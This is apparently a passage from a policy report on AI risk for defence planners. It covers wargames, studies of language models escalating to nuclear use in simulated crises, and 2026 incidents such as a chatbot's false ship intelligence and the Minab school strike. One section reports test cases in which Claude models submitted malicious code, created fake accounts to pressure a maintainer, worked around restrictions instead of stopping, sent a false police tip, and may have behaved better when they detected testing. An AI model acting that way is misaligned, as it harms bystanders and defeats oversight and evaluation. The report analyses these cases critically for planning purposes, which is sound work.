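A government cannot easily mobilise against China while asking it for close help with shared networks. Players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

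In every session, players wanted to shut down the machines at risk but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or what else a shutdown would disable. Many of the robots might come from abroad, in which case foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate. Some players wanted physical off switches, since an attacker who controlled a machine's software might be able to block a remote command. In two sessions, players worried that such switches would create security and civil-rights problems.

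Some of these results follow from how RAND wrote the scenario. The designers hid the attacker's identity in the first half, so players unsurprisingly wanted to know it. The conflict between the responses is more informative, because it would also exist in a real attack. The players differed from a typical cabinet. Smith and colleagues report that 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

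The designers put the attack in all four sessions, so running more sessions would not show how likely such an attack is. Four sessions are also too few to show what governments would usually do. If three of the four groups had chosen the same response, the true share among all similar groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six game sessions about the arrival of AGI. Players first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached it and asked the government for support. Players had to judge whether these claims were technically credible and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's,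 while those who worried more about the dangers of AI were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The disagreement was partly about which danger was worse, so better intelligence on China's programme would not have settled it alone.

The largest published set of these sessions concerns biology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance and early warning. They disagreed on issues including whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only increased it, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the groups that might misuse them.

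In both the cyberattack and AGI race scenarios, players thought the government could not quickly judge what an AI system could do, and that much of the necessary expertise was in private companies.

Another series, *Intelligence Rising*, has teams compete over the development of AI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China to slow China's AI development. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the world's most advanced chip factories. Reviewing 43 sessions over four years, the game's facilitators found that races between teams tended to destabilise the simulated world and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

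The Paris players learned that a measure meant to slow a rival may also provoke it. But the higher chance of invasion was the moderator's ruling, not a measured result. Moderators who expect races to be dangerous can make them so through their rulings in session after session.

### The AI companies' own exercises

In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026, extracted in Political Wire, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen if the public and politicians turned on them after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water.

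RAND's players asked how to protect the country, whereas the companies were preparing, with good reason, for anger at themselves. Political Wire commented that the companies would be broken up, however much they prepared, once Americans associated AI with the collapse of infrastructure.

A defence ministry would want to use exercises with AI companies to establish who could order a company to switch off a model that hospitals or military staff were using, and how quickly the company could tell whether its system had been involved in a crisis. The companies' own exercises are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies have considered these questions.

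In June 2024, federal officials, AI companies and cybersecurity firms held their first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Participants told Axios that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024).

### AI models playing the states

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries. Most models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

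That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed. When the researchers asked a model to simulate a team's discussion, the imaginary players agreed with one another far too readily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result, which is a serious weakness if a ministry wants to use a model as a stand-in for a particular foreign leader.

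In a longer contest, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely inspired by the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

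Payne also gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than intended, and only the side responsible knew that this was an accident.

In Payne's AI crisis simulations, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reported that figure for nuclear threats, but Payne's paper also gives it for actual use. The models differed in how far they escalated.

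| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7% is one case. Gemini chose all-out war. The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although some of the paper's footnotes describe them as choices.

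Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, the chance that all four games without one would be among its six losses would be only about 3%. However, Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. A ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would probably have judged it cautious.

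No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other became less aggressive only 25% of the time.

### Whether the models or the rules caused the escalation

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained ground in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a player that cared only about winning still had a strong reason to escalate one step further than its rival. Conceding while the rival held firm meant losing ground, which may be why no model did it.

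The way a wargame scores outcomes can change whether a player uses nuclear weapons. Suppose a player has a 40% chance of winning without them. Using them carries a 10% risk of all-out war, but if that is avoided, the chance of winning rises to 60%. If victory scores 1 and both defeat and all-out war score 0, using them has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, compared with 0.4 for holding back. If all-out war scores −2 instead, the expected score for using them falls to 0.34, so the same player would hold back.

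The briefings may also have affected the models' behaviour. Payne told them that one leader was unpredictable and had a high tolerance for risk, and at least one scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. When Gemini called its unpredictability a tool, it was partly following its briefing. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same briefings, and that each was consistent whichever side it played. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it does not show how often any of them would use nuclear weapons under different rules.

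In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested how goals affect escalation. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When the players set their own aims, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red also received new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear weapons were used only after League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

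They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list as Payne's did. Either difference could explain why their first two versions stayed peaceful. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer a third explanation, that models learn from texts that contain far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis.

League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, changing only the goals and the way players choose moves. If nuclear use occurred in 80 of 100 runs with a set goal and 40 of 100 without one, the difference would be 40 percentage points, give or take about 12. That would be enough to show that goals matter for that model in that scenario. Running the same model thousands of times would measure its behaviour more precisely, but it would not reveal a bias present in every run. To detect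 such a bias, researchers need to compare the results with other models, with people or with a calculated best strategy.

A model may also repeat history instead of responding to events in the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. This would be a particular problem in games about future crises, which are supposed to depart from the historical record.

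*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models without a contest. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, a model had to recommend one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

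Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8–22% of answers.

Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% arises because the first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of whole games. Payne's average game had about 31 decisions. If each independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one use. Reaching 95% would take about a 9% chance per decision. The rest of the gap could come from the rules, the different models or the presence of an opponent who retaliates.

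The country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than added pressure did. On average, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable because real nuclear doctrines differ. For example, the models sometimes cited China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first when explaining their advice to it. When the prompt also described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike, the rate rose significantly for three of the eight models, by at most eight percentage points.

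The language a model reasons in may also affect its recommendations. Touchent, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Limiting models to a fixed list of options can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 19% of answers. Most of the alternatives they proposed resembled an existing option with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

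None of these three later studies had human players, so they do not show whether experienced officials would use nuclear weapons less often than the models in Payne's game. No government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but people in a wargame do not face real deaths, and League and Dawson warn that games strongly bias human players towards action. A fair comparison would have people and models play under the same rules.

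The results also go out of date quickly. Payne expected newer versions to replace the tested models shortly, and they have. A ministry can reuse the tests but would have to run them on the model it plans to buy, with the instructions, documents and software its staff would use.

### People playing with AI advice

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the transfer of power to AI depicted in studies such as Payne's will not happen. One reason is that an AI system trusted with nuclear decisions would have to withstand an enemy's attempts to mislead it with false data. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

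Payne agrees that governments are not handing launch authority to chatbots, but he told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that governments already use AI to advise human strategists and influence their discussions. The most useful experiment for defence planners would therefore include a model and the people it advises. Jensen and colleagues list this as future work.

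For *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS ran crisis games as an experiment to test whether AI would make a nuclear crisis more or less likely. The players had at least ten years of national security experience. The games varied how much they knew about the AI involved, which is different from giving them its advice.

A direct test would give the same crisis to two groups of teams and show a model's recommendation to only one group. If 10% of teams would make a nuclear threat without advice and 20% would do so with it, a study would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In total, that is nearly eight times as many sessions as the 52 Girven reported. The study should also include some wrong recommendations to test whether people under pressure notice them.

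Even without such a test, Jensen and colleagues' results are a reason for buyers to be cautious. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who ask the same model the same question could therefore give their commander opposite advice, each believing that it matches the model's recommendation.

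Asking several times would expose this disagreement but would not show which answer was right. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not imply restraint.

### Lawson's objection to rehearsed disasters

Shortly after Curi's report, Lawson (2026) argued in *The Day After 2* that the AI companies were repeating a script from thirty years of cybersecurity debate. In this script, a catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless it is scared into acting sooner. News organisations then treat the scenario as evidence of a threat, because serious people are worried enough to rehearse it. Lawson compares such exercises to marketing aimed at Congress.

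The name "day after" recalls a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which 100 million Americans watched. RAND adopted the name for a planning method in the early 1990s. In a RAND scenario published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. By October 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, and Lawson observed that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

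The fact that one scenario turned out differently does not show that the danger was imaginary, and better defences may be part of the reason. But Lawson is right that rehearsing an event does not make it more likely. By Lawson's account, the AI companies expect the disaster within 6 to 12 months. The exercises add no evidence for that forecast, which anyone can check in October 2027.

Donors, like companies, have an interest in which disasters people imagine. RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency exercises partly with gifts from donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who have long funded work on catastrophic AI risk. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but funding can still affect which scenarios researchers have time to write.

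Lawson accepts that governments should plan for uncertain events, and the most useful findings from RAND's exercises hold even if the attack is unlikely. Players believed that the government had no workable plan for shutting down dangerous machines and too little ability to analyse an AI system quickly. Officials can check both claims without another game by asking the responsible agencies for the plan, the list of companies to call and the date of the last test. If the agencies have all three, the exercise showed only that the players did not know about them, which is a smaller problem and easier to fix.

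Scenario writers can also guard against the bias that Lawson describes. In Robot Insurgency, AI agents were responsible in every session. A ministry could run some sessions in which the cause is a criminal gang or a faulty software update, without telling the players beforehand. It would then learn whether players blamed AI too readily, as well as whether they could stop AI agents when those were responsible.

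The value of a precaution still depends on the probability of the event it guards against, which planners have to estimate from evidence outside the game. Suppose manual backups cost $100 million a year and would prevent $50 billion of damage in an attack like the one in the scenario. Leaving aside their other uses, they are worth buying if the chance of such an attack is above 1 in 500 a year. An exercise can help officials discover that the backups are missing and estimate the damage, but they cannot learn from it whether the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000.

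## What incidents and military use have shown so far

Past incidents are the most direct evidence about the dangers of AI. In 2026 a chatbot's error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, and AI may have contributed to a missile strike that killed more than a hundred children in Iran. In civilian life, thieves hijacked an AI tool at a cryptocurrency exchange, AI models interfered with real websites during tests, and economists argued about whether AI was already reducing office jobs. None of these events came close to a global catastrophe, but some included the first steps of sequences of events that researchers had previously only reasoned about.

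### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command who had intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East asked a chatbot about it. *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (ynet, 2026) reports that the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

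With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up this conclusion in the military's usual format for intelligence and sent it to colleagues. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence. A rough draft might have prompted more questions.

The military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board it, and aircraft took off. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and learned that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation.

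All of this comes from people CNN did not name. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passages that give the number of sources for each claim. Four people described the plan to intercept the ship, two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two people said aircraft were in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

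The Pentagon did not answer CNN. A defence official later told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning", neither confirming nor denying the account (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). The claim about a war is one person's opinion. Four sources are reasonable evidence that an operation was under way, though they may all have heard the same account inside the military.

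An older case suggests some caution about that opinion. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute, inspectors searched the cargo in Saudi Arabia and found none. American intelligence had been badly wrong, though AI played no part in the error. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to fighting. The comparison is not exact, because in 1993 the United States was not at war with Iran and did not storm the ship.

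In 2026, a person caught the problem by going back to the underlying intelligence. Human approval alone had not been enough, since officers had already prepared an operation based on the report. CNN's sources said that different parts of the military use different AI tools, with no single standard for verifying their output. Ships carrying nuclear weapons parts are extremely rare, so most alarms from even a fairly accurate tool would be false, as with missile warnings.

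Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they also want to know whether there have been other serious, undisclosed failures. There may have been, since a newsletter that Sommer (2026) reposted says that one of CNN's sources described such errors as not isolated.

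### Maven and the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with help from the Maven Smart System, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Maven is a command and intelligence platform, made by the American company Palantir, that combines data from many sources and helps staff find targets and plan strikes.

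A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. This is the rate at which weapons arrived, not the rate at which people chose targets, because planners normally prepare the opening strikes of a war long in advance. The average for the rest of the month was about 400 a day, and some of those targets were probably new. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an exceedingly small window to review the intelligence behind a strike.

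Checking targets could be feasible even at this pace. Half an hour of one person's time on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 people each working one eight-hour shift. The checks would help only if reviewers used evidence other than the data that put the target on the list.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the pace. The United States planned to hit several hundred targets in a day when it began bombing Iraq in earnest in March 2003, long before Maven existed. A fair comparison would need the number of analysts behind each campaign and the time they spent on each target.

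The strikes did not bring a quick victory. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with military success. This is evidence from only one war, but it is a reason to doubt that faster targeting alone gives a state a decisive advantage.

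*AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) describes media reports that American forces also used Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose chatbot, in operations in Iran and Venezuela. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract after the company refused to remove limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision in such operations, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the war's deadliest known mistake. Suppliers cannot easily learn from such failures if they do not know how their customers used the models.

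In March 2025, NATO's communications agency completed the purchase of the alliance's own version of Maven for the command that plans and runs NATO operations. Shared software helps allies work together, but it can also lead them to make the same mistake. If two allies consult the same platform and the same target data, their agreement about a target is not independent confirmation.

Iran's side has used AI too. Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked group that was using Claude to gather public information on American naval forces and turn it into targeting material. Anthropic could see this because the group used its service. A group running a downloaded model on its own computers would have been much harder to notice.

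### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of at least 123 children and notes that reported totals range from 150 to 175.

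The most detailed explanation comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about an internal Pentagon inquiry. The site once belonged to the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and American records still listed it as military. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, adds that commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military database.

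Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about a target. A spokesperson for Palantir, the supplier, replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not believe it was providing. A ministry could look for this form of automation bias before a war by asking users and the supplier separately what the software checks.

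Other explanations concern people and politics. Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting lists staff cuts among the causes. Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, cite a May 2026 evaluation by the Pentagon's inspector general in a letter about departures from the programme meant to prevent civilian deaths. Iran's foreign minister called the strike a calculated attack and a war crime. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American. However, officials told reporters that parts of the Pentagon had known within hours that the United States was responsible.

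As of 26 November, the Pentagon had published none of the findings from its inquiry into the strike on an Iranian girls' school. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the inquiry began in March. Investigators finished in April, according to the Russian broadcaster RT's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, which E. Pluribus Unum (2026) reposted as *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School*. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

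The available evidence suggests that the old record was the main cause and that AI may have contributed. Without Maven, the database would still have listed the site as a military target. An analyst working by hand might or might not have checked recent images and seen a school. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because officials had the wrong location for their intended target and their databases did not show where the embassy was. O'Connor recalls an even deadlier error made without AI, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people in 1988.

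The inquiry could narrow the dispute by publishing the records of what operators saw. These might show whether Maven displayed the age of the intelligence, whether anyone opened a recent image and how long the reviewer spent on the target. The failure was mostly human if the operator had an hour and a warning on the screen, but the system's design and the campaign's pace would deserve more of the blame if the operator had two minutes and no warning.

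Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. Lewis thinks that whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

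### The theft from Binance

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

The AI tool involved in the theft belonged to the victim, Binance, rather than to the attacker. The security executive Ori Segal told the Jerusalem Post that the victim's tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. An AI tool with access to a company's systems can be useful to whoever takes control of it, much like an employee's account.

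An earlier case supports part of Segal's argument. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, without needing to hijack an AI tool. The FBI blamed North Korea for that theft as well. The AI tool at Binance may still have been essential, even if every other step used old methods. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the thieves could have reached the money without it.

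Where the stolen money goes may matter more to a defence ministry than how it was stolen, because a civilian theft can help pay for a military threat. By the estimates Maas and colleagues cite for the cost of a North Korean warhead, $6.3 billion would pay for well over 100. The real number would be far lower, because thieves lose some of the money in laundering and North Korea has a limited supply of nuclear material.

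### AI models that reached real systems during tests

In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no harm resulted. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks.

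The institute then replayed the situation and found that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. Asking a model about its principles is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does.

Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but their output also more often included the claim that they were being tested. They may behave better in general, or only when they detect a test. A ministry deciding whether to trust a model in the field would have more reason to do so in the first case and less in the second.

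Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

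These are real cases of AI systems acting outside the limits people intended, but they are far from an AI system escaping human control altogether. Anthropic could cut the connection, and no model spread across the internet or successfully resisted shutdown. The delay in Philadelphia is more worrying, because a company cannot stop an action it has not noticed.

### Jobs

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America. These national figures do not suggest a sudden shock from AI. Two more detailed counts give different impressions of the underlying job market.

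Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people whom employers typically lay off or dismiss each month nationwide. Goldman also estimated that construction work connected to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend, so AI may so far have created more construction jobs than companies say it has eliminated through layoffs. Both figures are incomplete. Companies may blame AI for cuts they already wanted to make because investors like to hear it, or avoid mentioning AI because their workers dislike hearing it.

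The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two organizations attribute the gap to hires that companies never made, and they name AI as one possible cause.

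The decline since April 2023 may have causes other than AI. Many firms hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, and interest rates then rose sharply. The decline also began only a few months after the release of ChatGPT, before most companies could have reorganised their work around AI.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. From a hypothetical 60 million white-collar jobs in 2019, growth of 1.5% a year would bring the total to 66.6 million by 2026, while growth of 1.17% would bring it to 65.1 million. An error of a third of a percentage point could therefore produce a gap of 1.5 million jobs. The fall of 700,000 is stronger evidence that something changed, because it does not rely on a projection.

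Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing jobs within the same firms. High interest rates should reduce hiring fairly broadly, whereas AI should reduce it most in the tasks that AI does well. If hiring stays weak in those jobs after borrowing becomes cheaper, AI will be a more convincing explanation.

### How far the events were from a global catastrophe

None of the events in the table reaches the usual upper threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The Binance theft is below even $10 billion, a level of damage that Bostrom and Ćirković thought was clearly too small to count as a global catastrophe.

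| Event | Harm done | AI's causal share | What stopped or limited it | Distance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report about a Chinese ship | None known | Large, if CNN's sources are right | Officials rechecked the intelligence | No deaths or damage |
| School strike at Minab | About 156 deaths | Disputed; an old record was probably the main cause | Nothing | About 64,000 times fewer deaths |
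| Theft from Binance | $6.3 billion | Disputed; one step among several | Nothing stopped it in time | About 1,600 times less money |
| AI models in tests | A false police tip and other minor effects | Large, though people supplied the access | A spam filter caught the tip; Anthropic later cut internet access | No deaths or large losses |
| Weak white-collar hiring | Up to 1.5 million missing jobs | Unknown | Growth in other jobs limited it | More than 80 years of lost pay |

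The last figure assumes that AI caused the whole gap and that each missing job would have paid $80,000 a year, for a total of $120 billion a year.

The harm an event caused is a poor guide to how close it came to something much worse. The Minab strike killed many people but had no obvious way of leading to a global catastrophe. The false report harmed nobody, yet it nearly led the armed forces of one nuclear power to board a ship from another. A planner who ranked these events only by deaths and losses would put the false report last.

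### What a list of incidents can prove

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a mechanism exists. If CNN's sources are right, a chatbot's error can pass through a military reporting system and set an armed operation in motion. Before 2026, this was only a theoretical possibility. It is still conjecture that such an operation would lead to a war, because this one stopped before the boarding.

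Planners cannot calculate a failure rate from an incident without knowing how many times the system was used. If American analysts wrote 1,000 reports with AI that spring, one failure of this kind would be a serious problem, but if they wrote a million, it would be very rare. To judge whether the tool had made things worse, a ministry would also need the error rate of analysts working without AI.

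Civilian harm figures from the war on Iran cannot be used to calculate an error rate for AI targeting. RT's summary quotes the monitoring group Airwars as having tracked about 300 incidents of civilian harm in Iran. Dividing these by 13,000 targets gives 2.3%, but Airwars found it hard to tell American strikes from Israeli ones and cannot have found every incident. Some of the harm may have come from strikes on genuine military targets, and there is no public list of the strikes in which Maven played a part.

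Secrecy keeps many cases out of the public record. The false report became public about five months later, and only because people talked to journalists. Armed forces have strong reasons to hide their worst failures, and they have little reason to announce minor ones. Companies also differ in how much they disclose. Anthropic appears in several of these incidents, which could mean that its models misbehave more, or that it and the British institute publish more than others.

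News coverage also distorts the record, because a mistake is more newsworthy if AI made it. Bloomberg's sources described AI as one of several contributors at Minab. But the headline *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* presents Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike, and in Erfan's headline the Pentagon blames AI. A count based on headlines would include Minab as an AI failure and might miss a similar error that involved only an old map.

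Databases built from the news inherit these problems. The OECD's monitor sorts press articles into incidents, where an AI system caused harm, and hazards, where there was a credible risk of harm. One entry, OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026), covers the director's public remarks and export controls on two AI models, with no report of harm. Separating risk from harm is sensible, but the number of hazards can rise because officials give more speeches, even if AI has become no more dangerous.

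An armed force could get a much better estimate from its own files. It could pick 300 AI-assisted reports at random and check each against the original intelligence. If none contained a serious error, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. If six did, the best estimate would be 2%. A random sample would include routine cases that the press never covers, and the force could check 300 reports written without AI in the same way for comparison.

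### Whether a near miss is a warning or a success

Some people conclude from an event like the false report that the danger is greater than anyone thought, because a chatbot brought two nuclear powers close to a confrontation. Others conclude that the safeguards work, because officials caught the error in time. Both can be partly right, since the risk depends on how often errors get that far and how often the last check misses them.

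Suppose a ministry expected a false report to get as far as a boarding party once in 20 years, and thought the last check would miss half of such reports. It would put the chance of a mistaken boarding at 2.5% a year. If one such report came in the first year of heavy AI use and the check caught it, the ministry might reasonably expect one every ten years and lower the chance of a miss from a half to a third. Its estimate of the chance of a mistaken boarding would still rise to 3.3% a year.

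A ministry that already expected one such report a year would learn little about their frequency. It would learn mainly that the check worked, and would lower its estimate from one mistaken boarding every two years to one every three. The lesson therefore depends on what people were less sure of beforehand. Armed forces have only recently begun to write intelligence reports with chatbots and know little about how often serious errors get through, so the event is more a warning than a reassurance.

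Organisations tend to make the opposite mistake. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had found damage to the seals of its booster rockets after earlier flights. Because those shuttles had all returned safely, managers came to treat the damage as acceptable, even though each flight had used up some of the margin that kept the crew alive.

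If a rule required officials to re-examine the intelligence before any boarding, that rule will probably catch some future errors, but if the check happened only because one officer had a doubt, a tired or hurried officer might not have it next time. An inspector general could find out why the check happened by asking who requested the second look, when, and whether any procedure told them to.

Even without the last check, the false report might not have led to war. The boarding party might have found harmless cargo and left. China might have protested, as it did over the *Yinhe*, and a fight at sea might have ended with a few deaths and a telephone call between leaders. The event is therefore good evidence that a mistaken boarding nearly happened, but much weaker evidence that a war nearly did. A later error could start closer to war, for example with a false report of a missile launch,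 when officials might have only minutes to recheck the evidence.

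## How planners turn uncertain futures into preparations

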